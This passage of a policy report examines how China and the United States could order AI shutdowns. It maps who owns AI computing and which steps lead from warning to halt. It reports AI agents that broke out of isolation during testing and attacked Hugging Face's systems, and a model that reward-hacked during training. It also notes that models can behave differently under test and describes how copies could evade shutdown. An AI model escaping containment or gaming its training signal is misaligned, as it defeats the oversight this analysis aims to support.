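# State-ordered AI shutdown in China and the United States: who controls the computing and how fast it could be stopped

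## What a government would have to stop, and the steps from warning to halt

A state-ordered AI shutdown is a government order to stop training or using AI models, normally because officials think a model has become dangerous. China and the United States lead AI development, so an order from either government would reach many of the world's strongest models. Private companies own most of the computing infrastructure in the United States. In China, the state plans where computing hubs go and owns the big telecom operators, but private platforms such as Alibaba also run very large data centers.

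Both governments have begun to treat AI as a possible source of emergencies. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2025) notes that China's National Emergency Response Plan of February 2025 lists AI security incidents along with earthquakes and infectious diseases. In the United States, an export-control order in June 2026 led the developer Anthropic to withdraw two of its Claude models from all users.

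### Compute, weights and checkpoints

Compute means the chips, data centers and electricity that developers use to train and run AI models. The chips are mostly graphics processing units (GPUs), which perform many small calculations at once. During training, software feeds a model huge numbers of examples and, after each mistake, adjusts the strength of the connections between the model's artificial neurons. These strengths are called weights, which the law professor Rozenshtein (2026) describes in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* as the billions of numbers that make up a model. Anyone with a copy of the weights and enough chips can run the model.

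A training run is the whole computation that produces or improves a model. *MoFa* (2025), a paper on predicting the performance of training runs, reports that they take weeks or months on clusters of tens of thousands of GPUs. Hardware fails often, so engineers save copies of the run, called checkpoints, at intervals. *LayerCheck* (2026) defines a checkpoint as containing the weights, the optimizer state (a running record that guides the next adjustments to the weights) and the settings the software needs to resume the run.

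Inference is running a finished model to answer requests or carry out tasks. More and more of those tasks go to agents, which are models connected to software that lets them run code, browse the web or send messages. Developers of frontier models, the most capable ones at a given time, often run them on servers rented from a hyperscaler, a company such as Amazon, Microsoft, Google or Alibaba that has very large data centers. Customers use these models over the internet and never receive the weights. Anyone can download an open-weight model's weights and run them.

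### Three different tasks

A large training run is easy to interrupt. Its GPUs work in lockstep, and according to *MoFa* the failure of one can halt the entire job. Meta counted 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days while training Llama 3 405B, or nearly eight a day, as cited in Lablup's *From Detection to Recovery* (2026). Keeping a run stopped is harder, because engineers have automated restarts to deal with such failures. On the 504-GPU cluster that Lablup studied, the median time between automatic restart attempts was 11 minutes, though only 4 of 12 series of retries succeeded. To keep a run stopped, a government would have to keep the developer away from the chips or the checkpoints, and a developer with a checkpoint and a second cluster could carry on elsewhere.

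If a model runs only on servers that the developer controls, the developer can withdraw it from every customer without visiting anyone's premises. The weights still exist, though, and the company's own staff can keep using the model unless the order covers them too. Withdrawal also doesn't undo messages already sent or payments already made. Perez (2026) notes in *The Law of Stop*, a study of how law has handled the halting of dangerous machines, that other systems may still carry out instructions an agent has already issued.

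Disabling every copy is the hardest of the three. According to *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026), training a frontier model may take 10,000 or 100,000 GPUs, but a cluster of only a few can run it. The weights of the top open models come to about one terabyte, which fits on a portable drive. Ordinary training also spreads copies across many chips and leaves many checkpoints behind. A developer that deleted everything could not prove it, because nobody has solved how to verify deletion. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that a developer cannot recall weights once it has published them.

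*Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) partly answers this by arguing that running an open-weight model at scale still takes specialized chips, typically in central clusters that most people cannot afford, and that governments can intervene there. The two claims are compatible. Controlling the big clusters would limit how many copies of a model can work at once, which matters a great deal if the threat is a million automated hackers. It would do much less against a danger that needs only one copy and enough time.

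### Where a stop can take hold

Perez lists six places where someone could halt a running agent: the model, its interfaces to tools, the server that runs the agent's program, the servers that run the model, the processors they run on, and the power supply. Different parties tend to control these places, and a halt at any one of them leaves something running. A government could choose among roughly five levels of shutdown.

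| Level | What stops | What can carry on | Who has to act |
|---|---|---|---|
| One account | One customer's or one agent's access | The model, for everyone else; the same customer under another name | The developer or a cloud company |
| One model | All new output from that model | Tasks already passed to other systems; the developer's other models | The developer |
| One company | All its models and training runs | Copies that other organizations hold | The company's management and the firms that rent it computing |
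| One data center | Everything on its chips, including unrelated customers' work | The same model or training run at another site | The data-center operator |
| One region's power supply | Everything that depends on the grid there | Sites with their own generators; copies in other regions | The utility or grid operator |

Measures further down the table require less precise knowledge of the target and do more damage. Officials must know which account to close, but to black out a region they need only believe that the machine is somewhere in it. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) proposes a similar sequence for a system that actively works against human control. It starts with closer monitoring and the isolation of single systems, then moves to cutting networks and denying compute, and ends with shutting off power and industrial production. Gruetzemacher would reserve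 the last step for threats to human survival, because losing power on that scale could kill people who depend on medical equipment. A power cut is also poorly suited to smaller emergencies because it may corrupt the logs that investigators would need to work out what happened.

### From warning to halt

Frameworks for AI emergencies usually run from detection and verification through containment to recovery, with little detail on much of what takes time inside a government. Between the first warning and a confirmed halt, somebody has to notice the danger, decide to act, find legal authority, deliver the order, carry it out and confirm that it worked. The time to stop covers only the period from the order to the confirmed end of the activity, so a state with a very short time to stop could still act weeks too late if the earlier steps are slow.

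*Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025) found that detecting a loss of control currently depends on tests before release and developers' own monitoring, with little checking by outsiders. Models may also behave differently in tests than in use.

Officials must next decide whether to order a halt, which could take an hour or a year. Somani and colleagues found no clear thresholds for when a loss of control should set off an emergency response. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes the difficulty as an "evidence dilemma" because acting early may impose a useless or harmful measure, while waiting for proof may leave the public exposed.

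Perez stresses that the legal authority to stop a machine and the practical ability to do it often belong to different parties. A regulator may have the power to order a shutdown but no access to the servers, and the person who first sees the danger may have neither.

Delivering a shutdown order is simple when one developer serves a model from its own machines. It takes longer if the developer rents from several cloud companies, or if officials have an internet address but do not yet know whose chips are behind it. Carrying out the order can mean anything from revoking a password to powering down a building. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (Barnett, Scher and Abecassis, 2025) rates some of the tools for halting AI as ready and others as lacking even a working prototype.

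Some parts of a shutdown are easier to confirm than others. Anyone can check that a public service has stopped responding. An inspector can verify that chips have no power. Barnett mentions this as a last resort between states that do not trust each other's monitoring. Nobody can yet verify that no copy of a model's weights remains.

State ownership of a data center most directly affects how a shutdown order is delivered and executed, because the state can instruct its own managers. Ownership may also shorten the search for legal authority, since an owner generally needs no special statute to switch off its own equipment, although contracts with customers may complicate this. Confirming the shutdown is also easier because the owner can let inspectors in.

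Ownership helps less with noticing a problem. A data center owner can see how much power a tenant uses, but can't tell much from that about what the tenant's model is doing. Ownership may even slow the decision to stop a system. Perez observes that whoever profits from a system may lack an incentive to interrupt it, and a government that has invested in data centers is in that position too. Ownership also doesn't guarantee control, since a state-owned telecom operator may rent its servers to a private developer whose engineers hold all the passwords.

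### Three test cases

How much each step matters depends on the emergency. Three cases cover most of the range.

The first case is a *public model* that turns out to be dangerous after release. One developer holds the weights and serves the model to millions of customers. The June 2026 suspension is the nearest real example. Outsiders can test such a model, so a warning may come from anywhere. The developer can withdraw the model centrally, but arguing over whether the danger justifies the disruption is likely to take time.

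An *unreleased model* may misbehave during training or while the developer uses it internally. It has no customers to cut off, and outsiders may know nothing about the problem. Something close to this happened in July 2026, when OpenAI was testing its models' hacking abilities with reduced safeguards. Perez recounts that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another found a way to communicate and reached the open internet. About 700 of them compromised the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion without knowing where it came from. OpenAI took four more days to trace it to its own agents.

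Developers also halt work without outsiders knowing at the time. In February 2026, Anthropic rolled back the training of its Mythos Preview model after finding reward hacking, in which a model earns a high score by exploiting flaws in the scoring. It disclosed this in August, so a government relying on public information would have learned of the problem six months late. A halt inside a laboratory can also be partial. In August 2026, OpenAI could not rule out that Astra, a model in development, had reached the company's critical threshold for hacking ability. It paused the internal work that did not meet stricter security controls and continued developing the model in isolation.

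The last case is a *spread model*, whose copies have left the developer's control. The developer may have published the weights, a thief may have taken them, or the model may have copied itself to other machines. Barnett and colleagues consider a shutdown relatively straightforward technically if the copies are still only in data centers. If the copies have reached large numbers of personal computers, it is unclear whether a shutdown is feasible. An order to the original developer would then accomplish little, even if the company obeyed immediately.

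### Two presumptions about speed

Many people presume that China could stop faster because its government plans centrally and can command both state and private firms, and this has some basis. Zhang and colleagues describe a national emergency system, in place since the early 2000s, that assigns responsibilities in advance and lets officials mobilize resources rapidly. China has used it for natural disasters, severe accidents and epidemics. However, they judge that preparedness for AI emergencies remains underdeveloped. Officials using the general system would not necessarily know which computing cluster holds a model's checkpoint.

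Barnett reports that relatively few large data centers hold the vast majority of AI chips, weighted by performance, and that most AI chips are in the United States. This gives some support to the view that a handful of large American companies would be as easy for a government to reach as state-owned ones. On that view, concentration matters more than who owns the machines, because officials who need to call only five chief executives have little need for a planning ministry. But Barnett's evidence only concerns how easily officials could find the chips. It doesn't show whether the companies would comply at once or go to court, or whether anyone in government has the power to give the order.

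Several kinds of evidence bear on the disagreement, and each is incomplete. Ownership records identify who holds the buildings and chips, though not always who controls the work done on them. Legal texts set out what officials may order but seldom how long it would take. Orders that governments have carried out are the closest thing to a measurement of how long a halt takes, though there are few of them, and some concerned other activities, such as Bitcoin mining. Engineering data show how long the machines take to stop once someone has decided to stop them. The evidence on the spread model and on the decision itself is mostly scenario studies and policy arguments.

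## Ownership records: who runs AI computing in China

In mid-2026 China's three state-owned telecom operators, China Mobile, China Telecom and China Unicom, reported AI computing capacity equal to roughly a tenth of the national total. The rest belongs to private platforms, independent data-center companies, local governments and research institutes, but there is no public breakdown of their shares.

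### East Data West Computing

East Data West Computing, the program for steering data centers inland, began as a development strategy in Guizhou, a poor province in the southwest. In the early 2010s, officials there set out to use the province's cool weather and plentiful hydropower to attract data centers. Tencent, Huawei, Apple and all three telecom operators came, according to China Brief's *Energy and AI Coordination in the ‘Eastern Data Western Computing’ Plan* (2025). In May 2021, four national agencies adopted the idea for the whole country: the National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), which is China's economic planning agency, the Central Cyberspace Affairs Commission, the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT) and the National Energy Administration.

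The agencies named eight regions as national hubs and marked out ten clusters inside them for large data centers. The three eastern hubs are Beijing-Tianjin-Hebei, the Yangtze River Delta around Shanghai, and the Guangdong-Hong Kong-Macau area. The five western hubs are Chengdu-Chongqing, Guizhou, Inner Mongolia, Gansu and Ningxia.

The planners wanted to run computing on the west's renewable power and bring investment to regions that had received little. They gave the four most remote hubs work that can tolerate delay, such as offline analysis and backup storage. Training AI models also suits these hubs, because no user is waiting for an instant answer.

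By August 2024 the program had received more than 200 billion yuan, including 44 billion ($6 billion) from the government. Nearly four-fifths therefore came from other investors, some of them state-owned companies. *More Than Meets the AI* (2025), by the Estonian think tank ICDS, credits the program with more capacity, more efficient data centers and a larger share of renewable power, despite problems in carrying it out.

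Some sites have grown very fast. Qingyang, in Gansu, had no large server halls in 2021. By the end of 2025 it had 110 EFLOPS of computing capacity, and People's Daily's *How is China Building a National Integrated Computing Power Network?* (2026) projected over 200 by the end of 2026. One EFLOPS is a billion billion calculations per second, or about what a thousand Nvidia H100 chips can do at 16-bit precision, which Chinese officials use for these totals.

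### The 80 percent figure

China had 1,880 EFLOPS of AI computing capacity at the end of March 2026, with more than 80 percent of it in the eight hubs, according to official data that the state broadcaster CGTN (2026) published. That share is plausible. ChinaTalk's *“Eastern Data, Western Compute” is Fake* lists the ten provinces and cities with the most computing, using 2025 data from CAICT, a research institute under MIIT. Eight of them are in hub regions: Hebei, Beijing, Shanghai, Jiangsu, Zhejiang, Guangdong, Guizhou and Inner Mongolia. The other two are Shanxi and Shandong. But the share doesn't mean that computing has moved west, because the hubs include the big coastal cities and their surroundings and would hold a large share even if no company had moved servers inland.

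CGTN and People's Daily both printed the figure without explaining whether officials had counted whole regions or only the ten clusters. Trivium China's *Ding Xuexiang tours data centers to push compute buildout* (2026) allows a partial check. It puts Inner Mongolia at 277 EFLOPS, or about 17 percent of the national total (15 percent of the March figure). The other seven hubs would then need to hold more than 60 percent together, which is easy if officials counted all of Hebei, Jiangsu and Guangdong but probably much harder if they counted only the clusters.

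ChinaTalk argues that the slogan never accurately described where Chinese computing is. It says most new capacity goes to the outskirts of rich eastern cities, with Beijing spilling over into Hebei and Shanghai into Jiangsu, Zhejiang and Anhui. The NDRC had justified the program by noting that electricity can account for 70 percent of a data center's operating costs, but ChinaTalk estimates that it accounts for only about 5 percent of the full three-year cost of a 400-megawatt site, because chips and construction cost far more. Finding skilled staff is another obstacle, since a 2021 industry report placed 87.5 percent of China's data-center workers in the north, east and south.

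Official sources acknowledge that most demand is in the east. Guo Mingjun of the NDRC's State Information Center told People's Daily that the hubs form a national "reservoir" of computing, and the newspaper presented the 80 percent share as a sign of increasing concentration. The official solution to distance is better cable, and companies have built more than 70 transmission channels between hubs and other key regions. However, state television's Xinwen Lianbo conceded in *A Rapidly Expanding Computing Network Set to Create Millions of Jobs* (2026) that east-west fiber was struggling to keep up with computing capacity.

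ChinaTalk has the stronger argument about the slogan, because three of the hubs were in the east from the start. But it exaggerates when it describes the west as a handful of data centers serving a sparse local population. That description is hard to reconcile with Inner Mongolia's share, or with the region's plan to invest 731 billion yuan in computing. Projects already running account for less than 8 percent of that planned investment.

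State operators and private companies both have data centers in China's computing hubs, so a hub address does not show who owns a site. In and around the Zhangjiakou cluster near Beijing, Alibaba, Tencent and the independent companies GDS and Chindata have sites alongside the three state operators. China Brief described Chindata as backed by the US investment firm Bain Capital. In Inner Mongolia, 20 of China's 30 leading private computing companies had set up by mid-2026, with combined investment of more than 200 billion yuan, according to China Daily's *China bolsters construction of national computing network* (2026).

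### What the national computing network can see and schedule

The national computing network is a project to link data centers under many owners. Schaefer's *Technology in China's 15th Five-Year Plan* explains that it is meant to pool computing and send work to underused data centers. Although officials like to compare it to the power grid, the network moves tasks and data to machines with room for them, so it can direct only the work that somebody submits to it.

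Officials can already monitor much of this computing. A test platform at Pengcheng Laboratory in Shenzhen displays real-time data on 1,370 EFLOPS, about 72 percent of the March total. It covers the ten clusters and some places outside the hubs. Since the hubs held more than 80 percent of the country's capacity, at least 7 percent of that capacity must have been inside a hub but not shown on the platform. In September 2026 MIIT announced that it had achieved coordinated nationwide monitoring, though China Daily's *Nation's smart computing scale surges* (2026) gave no new percentage.

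The laboratory says its data cover the distribution of resources, workload and utilization. Officials could use such data to see which large clusters were running at full capacity, but not what work they were doing.

Scheduling is less advanced than monitoring. Xinwen Lianbo reported that in June 2026 researchers at Pengcheng were still developing a command center for large computing tasks. Zhang Huawei, product manager of China Mobile's scheduling platform, told People's Daily that the question of whether the network needs a unified scheduling authority at all would have to be settled in practice. If nobody has yet decided who should assign jobs across the country, probably no one can cancel them nationwide yet.

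Joining China's computing scheduling platforms is largely voluntary so far. In MIIT's *Action Plan for the High-Quality Development of Computing Power Infrastructure* (2023), six agencies encouraged "all parties to explore" a multi-level scheduling system. In *上海市数据局、上海市通信管理局关于征集第一批算力生态合作伙伴的通知* (2026), the Shanghai Data Bureau invited suppliers to apply as partners in the city's own dispatch platform and to promise to connect, report their data and provide a stable service. The national service platform works as a marketplace, with more than 200 providers and 10,000 business users.

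In May 2025, MIIT set a further goal of connecting the "public" computing resources of China's leading computing companies by 2026, Huanqiu reported. "Public" seems to mean the capacity these companies rent to outsiders, not the clusters they keep for their own models.

Some sites have closer ties to the network. According to the Chinese newspaper report *织就算力一张网* (2026), a supercomputing center in Zhengzhou with tens of thousands of Chinese-made accelerator chips is part of the national dispatch system. An executive at the company involved said dispatching had raised the network's utilization from under 50 percent to full load.

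None of these accounts mentions a command for stopping a job on a machine that the state does not own. A platform that places a job can presumably cancel it too, so it may be able to stop work that customers buy through the marketplace. But a training run that Alibaba starts on its own cluster never passes through the platform.

China Telecom's scheduling platform, Xirang, combines the company's own computing with capacity connected from others. In its *Announcement of Interim Results for the Six Months Ended 30 June 2026* (2026), China Telecom reported 70.8 EFLOPS of its own and 118.8 EFLOPS including the connected capacity. The company wants the platform to provide "full-domain visibility, availability, and controllability", but it does not explain whether it could shut down a partner's machines against the partner's wishes.

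### Idle machines and mixed chips

If officials stopped a training run, the developer's chance of resuming it elsewhere would depend partly on how many machines were idle. Plenty were idle in 2025, when many data centers were running at 20 to 30 percent of capacity and investors had scrapped more than 100 projects in 18 months, according to Tom's Hardware's *China is developing nation-spanning network to sell surplus data center compute power*, which drew on Reuters. ChinaTalk cites one center, 20 kilometers outside a western city, where the racks were less than half full and the installed servers were running at under 30 percent.

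A year later, the big operators were describing a shortage. China Mobile's *Interim Report 2026* (2026) gives a utilization rate above 90 percent, and China Telecom reported 94 percent. Yang (2026) reports in *腾讯汤道生：算力网系统远比想象复杂 关键是要把算力资源用好* that Tencent's president told investors the company had long been unable to buy the GPUs it wanted. The developer Moonshot paused new subscriptions after releasing its Kimi K3 model because it was close to its server limit, according to Creative Strategies' *China’s AI Arms Race Runs Through Its Chips*.

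The operators report the utilization rates themselves, and smaller western centers may still be half empty. Even so, a developer that lost a large cluster in late 2026 would probably have more trouble finding a spare one than in 2025.

Differences between chips make moving jobs harder still. Nvidia's chips use software called CUDA and Huawei's use CANN, so engineers usually have to adapt a job before it can switch from one to the other. The operators have made some progress. China Telecom's platform supports more than 20 kinds of chips, and China Unicom's *2026 Interim Results Announcement* (2026) describes large-scale production use of mixed chips for training and inference across regions. But CAICT's *智能算力服务研究报告* (2026), published in April, still listed mixed chips among the main constraints on the industry. The incompatibility hinders state dispatchers, and it would also hinder a developer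 trying to evade a shutdown order.

### Capacity by owner

The most precise ownership figures come from the three telecom operators' results for the first half of 2026. They can be roughly compared with the national total of 2,185 EFLOPS that China Daily gives for the end of June.

| Owner | AI computing capacity, June 2026 | Share of national total | What the figure covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| China Mobile | 112.7 EFLOPS | 5% | Its own and rented capacity |
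| China Telecom | 70.8 EFLOPS | 3% | Its own capacity only |
| China Unicom | Over 45 EFLOPS | 2% | Not specified |
| Everyone else | About 1,960 EFLOPS | 90% | No public breakdown |

Adding the outside capacity on China Telecom's platform would bring the operators' share to about 13 percent. The percentages could be off by more than that adjustment, because only China Mobile states the precision at which it counted. Still, only a very large error would mean that the three operators own most Chinese AI computing.

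These numbers understate how many buildings the telecom operators control. China Telecom's data centers have a power capacity of nearly 8 gigawatts, and China Unicom has 1.15 million standard server cabinets. The operators also rent space to customers who bring their own servers, and they can cut the power to those servers. China Mobile earned 19 billion yuan from data centers in the half-year, compared with 5.3 billion from AI computing services.

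Much less information is available on local governments. China had nearly 150 working AI computing centers in late 2024, and nearly 400 more under construction or planned, according to a state newspaper that ChinaTalk cites. The count doesn't separate local-government centers from private ones. The NDRC has since banned small computing projects that local authorities pay for.

Capital spending gives some idea of the private platforms' scale. Tencent spent 31.9 billion yuan in the first quarter of 2026. China Telecom spent about the same amount over six months, and its total included phone and cable networks as well as data centers.

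ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* estimates that Chinese customers bought about 1.5 million of Nvidia's H20 chips, a model designed to comply with US export rules, before sales stopped in April 2025. Those chips total about 220 EFLOPS, nearly as much as the three state operators reported for all their computing a year later. Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance, the company behind TikTok, were among the main buyers. TechIntelPro's *China Hyperscalers Push AI Innovation Despite GPU Limits*, summarizing research by the consultancy Omdia, found that these companies used the H20s mostly for their own projects and seldom offered them to cloud customers.

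The amount of AI computing Huawei owns is harder to determine because the company both makes chips and runs data centers. ChinaTalk estimates that Huawei has made about 1.25 million of its main AI chips, and that these account for more than three-quarters of the computing power of all Chinese-made AI chips. Huawei sells many of them, and the number it keeps is not public.

ChinaTalk's overall estimate is 2.8 million H100-equivalents, with a 90 percent range from 1.8 to 4.8 million. About 1.8 million of these are inside China, and the rest are machines abroad that Chinese firms use remotely. CCPIT's *China ranks second globally in intelligent computing power* (2026) gives the official total for the end of 2025 as 1,590 EFLOPS, equivalent to about 1.6 million H100s. The 1.8 million and 1.6 million figures come from quite different methods, so their rough agreement is some reason to trust the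 national total.

Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners*, the most detailed public database of its kind, does not show who owns the chips in China. It puts all Chinese customers into one category, which Epoch AI warns does not mean government ownership. Smuggled chips make up about a quarter of the computing that ChinaTalk estimates is inside China, and their owners have good reason not to disclose them.

### Where the leading developers run their models

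Officials couldn't use even a complete list of chip owners to find a particular model, because most frontier developers use other companies' chips, according to Epoch AI. China's big platforms are an exception, since companies such as Tencent train their models on their own chips. The state telecom operators are also an exception. China Telecom develops the Xingchen family of models and China Mobile develops the Jiutian family, so the state controls both the developers and a large supply of computing.

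DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax are independent companies that have disclosed little about where they train their models, and company registers contain only hints. WireScreen (2026), which traces corporate ownership, found that Tencent has invested in all five start-ups known as China's "AI tigers" and Alibaba in three. Both investors sell cloud computing, but a stake in a developer doesn't prove that the developer trains on the investor's machines.

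A single training run may use computing from several companies. *China Securities Journal* quoted Fang Lei of the computing supplier Jiuzhang, who said a developer could buy capacity from several companies and use it together over fast private lines. Fang thinks customers should decide how to combine the capacity and will build their own systems to do it. A shutdown order to any one supplier would then interrupt the run but not end it.

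Control over serving models to users is even more dispersed. Many leading Chinese models are open-weight, so any company with suitable chips can offer them. Hugging Face's *On the Shifting Global Compute Landscape* reports that Chinese hosts increasingly run such models on chips from Huawei and its smaller rival Cambricon. China Unicom offers more than 200 models on its platform, China Telecom 142, and the national marketplace more than 300. To withdraw a model from private hosts as well, the government would need legal powers that do not depend on ownership.

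### The 2 trillion yuan building plan

The state's share may soon grow. In June 2026 the NDRC and other agencies were drafting a plan to spend around 2 trillion yuan ($295 billion) on data centers over five years, according to Bloomberg's *China preparing US$295 bil plan to fund nationwide AI buildout*. Bloomberg's unnamed sources said that state firms such as China Mobile and China Telecom would operate most of the centers and that Chinese suppliers would provide at least 80 percent of the technology. Government debt and state funds would supply most of the money. With planned power grid work included, the total could reach 5 trillion yuan or more.

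Discussions were at an early stage, and the sum left out spending by private firms such as Alibaba and Tencent. The planners hoped to connect the country's scattered data centers by 2028. The most important detail for a shutdown is how the state network would work alongside the private hubs, which Bloomberg found unclear.

Trivium China's *China’s USD 295 billion AI buildout is old news* (2026) objects that officials had already given the same figure in January 2025. The two figures may not cover quite the same money, since the officials were projecting the total investment the buildout would bring about, whereas Bloomberg's sources described mainly public funding. Trivium China also calls the sum small, at about $60 billion a year compared with the $760 billion that US hyperscalers were set to invest in 2026.

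In September MIIT set a target of 9,800 EFLOPS by 2030, about four and a half times the June 2026 level. If the state operators ran half of the new capacity, their share would rise from about a tenth to about two-fifths. Omdia expects the reported plan to give the operators a more central role in Chinese AI, according to RCR Wireless' *China's reported AIDC plan could put telcos at center of AI ecosystem*. Their share will depend heavily on how quickly Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent build.

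### The state-owned grid

The state has leverage over private data centers through their electricity supply, regardless of who owns the chips. State-owned companies run China's main power grids, and a grid company can cut off a data center without the owner's cooperation. In Guizhou, the local grid company is a subsidiary of China Southern Power Grid, and by 2023 data centers were using 60 percent of the electricity in the Gui'an New Area, the province's main data-center district.

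Cutting power to data centers is slightly more complicated when some of their electricity bypasses the main grid. In May 2026, a 500-megawatt solar station began supplying a data-center park in Zhongwei, Ningxia, through dedicated lines, with wind power filling in when the panels are idle. The station belongs to China Datang, a state-owned power company, so the government could still have it switched off, but would have to contact Datang as well as the grid operator. The government could not cut power through state-owned companies if the supply came from a privately owned plant with its own lines.

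### From ownership to control

State ownership matters most where there is a working chain of command. The three telecom operators answer to the State-owned Assets Supervision and Administration Commission, one of the six agencies behind the 2023 computing plan. In 2026 China Mobile set up an Office of Computing Power as part of a move to centralized scheduling. Officials who wanted to stop work running on China Mobile's machines would have an obvious person to call, but none of the three operators has published how long it would take to carry out a shutdown order.

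Small government shareholdings don't provide comparable control. WireScreen traced 18.1 percent of Moonshot's Beijing company to eighteen government bodies, from the national pension fund with 7.4 percent to a district office with 0.1 percent. None of them appears on the company's share register, because they invested through funds and partnerships. They could share in Moonshot's profits, but there is no sign that they could tell its engineers to end a training run.

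The state also has influence over private data centers, which depend on local officials for land and tax breaks, and on state companies for electricity and often for fiber. Chindata signed a ten-year cooperation agreement with a state-owned investment group in Zhangjiakou before opening several sites there. A manager who depends on the state in these ways might well obey a phone call from an official, even if the state owns no part of the business. Share registers don't record this kind of influence, so they probably understate how much of China's computing the government could stop.

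Ownership records are least useful for stopping an unreleased model on a private company's own cluster. The government could order the grid company to cut the power, but it would need the developer's engineers to cooperate to stop only that model.

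## Ownership records: who runs AI computing in the United States

At the end of 2025, seven American companies owned nearly four-fifths of the world's AI computing power. Researchers can name these owners and estimate how much each has, which nobody can do for most of China's computing. Researchers have a harder time telling who uses the machines, because OpenAI and Anthropic, two of the leading developers, rent almost all the computing they use.

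### From government laboratories to companies

The US government used to own the strongest AI machines. In 2019 these were Summit and Sierra, two Energy Department supercomputers for scientific research. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz and colleagues, 2025), a survey of large clusters worldwide, found that governments and universities owned about 60 percent of the computing power in its dataset in 2019, but only about 15 percent by 2025. Companies' share rose from under 40 percent to about 80 percent over the same period. In March 2025, about 75 percent of the computing power in the dataset was in the United States and about 15 percent was in China.

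The survey covered only 10 to 20 percent of the world's AI supercomputers. Governments disclose their machines more readily than companies do, so the private share was probably even higher than the survey's figure.

The Energy Department's Frontier supercomputer, at Oak Ridge in Tennessee, still held the record in mid-2023. It has the computing power of about 14,600 Nvidia H100 chips, or 1 percent of what SpaceX now has at its largest site. The department could order its own laboratories to stop work on such a machine, but that would barely affect the leading developers, who rely on computing that companies own.

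### Capacity by owner

Epoch AI, the research institute behind the AI Chip Owners database, found that five hyperscalers (Google, Microsoft, Amazon, Meta and Oracle) owned 71 percent of the world's AI computing at the end of 2025, up from 63 percent in early 2024. It starts from chip makers' sales and works out who bought the chips, using company accounts, analysts' estimates and, for SpaceX, the capacity of its data centers. It measures computing in H100-equivalents, the number of H100 chips with the same peak speed.

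Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) puts Google's holdings at about 5 million H100-equivalents, roughly a quarter of the world total, which implies a total of about 20 million. Network World's *Google owns the most AI compute, and it built it its way* (2026) gives Epoch AI's estimates for the other four hyperscalers. Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives the figures for SpaceX and for CoreWeave, which specializes in renting out AI chips.

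| Owner | H100-equivalents, end of 2025 | Share of world total |
|---|---|---|
| Google | About 5 million | 25% |
| Microsoft | Just under 3.5 million | 17% |
| Amazon | About 2.5 million | 13% |
| Meta | 2.25 million | 11% |
| Oracle | Just over 1 million | 5% |
| CoreWeave | 0.85 million | 4% |
| SpaceX (then xAI) | 0.55 million | 3% |
| All Chinese companies | About 1 million | 5% |
| Everyone else | About 3.4 million | 17% |

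The last row is the rest of the 20 million. It includes dozens of smaller chip-rental companies, known as neoclouds, projects promoted by governments outside the United States, and Tesla, which reported 120,000 H100-equivalents. These holdings are probably quite scattered. CoreWeave has cited an outside estimate that it is bigger than the next 15 neoclouds in the United States and Europe combined.

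The table is a year old, and SpaceX in particular has added a lot of computing since then. Its largest site now has more than two and a half times as much as the whole company owned at the end of 2025.

### The largest sites

Epoch AI tracks 99 large AI data centers, most of them in the United States, using satellite images, building permits and company statements. Their computing equipment can draw 15.7 gigawatts. Cooling and other overhead bring the total to 20.4 gigawatts, nearly twice New York City's peak demand. Texas has 15 of the sites, Ohio and Virginia have seven each, and Nebraska and Iowa have four each.

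The five largest sites belong to five different companies. SpaceX's Colossus 2, in Memphis, is the largest, with 1,246 megawatts for its computing equipment. Amazon's site in New Carlisle, Indiana, which Anthropic uses, has 1,037. Oracle has 824 megawatts of chips in Abilene, Texas, which OpenAI uses. Meta's Prometheus, in Ohio, has 676 megawatts, and Microsoft's Fairwater Atlanta has 636.

Together these five have 28 percent of the power at the tracked sites. Google owns the most AI chips but none of the five largest sites, so it presumably spreads its chips over more locations. A government stopping Google's computing one building at a time would have to shut down more buildings than you would expect from the ownership table.

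### The layers at one site

Several companies may control different parts of the same data center. In 2024, Core Scientific agreed to rebuild one of its data centers, in Dalton, Georgia, for CoreWeave's chips. According to Epoch AI's site data, as republished by Globaia (2026), CoreWeave has about 12,750 Nvidia chips there and OpenAI may be renting them, though Epoch AI marks OpenAI's role as speculative. An electricity supplier, and possibly a separate landowner, would bring the number of parties to as many as five.

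| Layer | Example | How it could stop a job | What else would stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Landowner | A landlord who leases out the plot | End the lease or refuse entry, with no direct control of the chips | Everything on the site, probably after a long legal process |
| Data-center operator | Core Scientific in Dalton | Turn off the power or cooling in a hall | All other work in that hall |
| Cloud company | CoreWeave in Dalton; Amazon in New Carlisle | Suspend the customer's account or shut down its servers | The customer's other work on those servers |
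| AI developer | Anthropic in New Carlisle | Cancel the job | Nothing else |
| Electricity supplier | A utility or an on-site power plant | Cut the supply | Everything without backup power |

Only the developer can reliably identify a specific computing job. A cloud company knows which servers each customer rents, but it may not know whether each server is training a model or answering users' questions. The building's operator may also have other tenants. For example, SpaceX keeps about 12,400 chips in part of an Atlanta building owned by the data-center company QTS, so cutting power to the whole building would also affect QTS's other customers there.

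A data center can also have more than one electricity supplier. Abilene has gas turbines on site as well as grid substations, so officials would need to deal with both. Most large data centers have diesel generators too.

The number of companies involved varies by site. SpaceX owns the chips at its Memphis sites and runs the data centers itself. In Vineland, New Jersey, the neocloud Nebius owns the chips and Microsoft probably rents them. Epoch AI notes that Microsoft passes on some of its neocloud capacity to its own customers, so the company running a model may have no contract with the company that owns the chips. In that case, an official who started with the building would have to follow two or three contracts to find the developer.

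A supplier may also be able to cut off a customer faster than its contract allows. According to SpaceX's share prospectus, quoted in Willison (2026), either SpaceX or Anthropic can end their computing agreements on 90 days' notice. SpaceX could presumably disconnect the servers much sooner, but it would need some other legal ground, such as a government order.

### Where the leading developers train and serve their models

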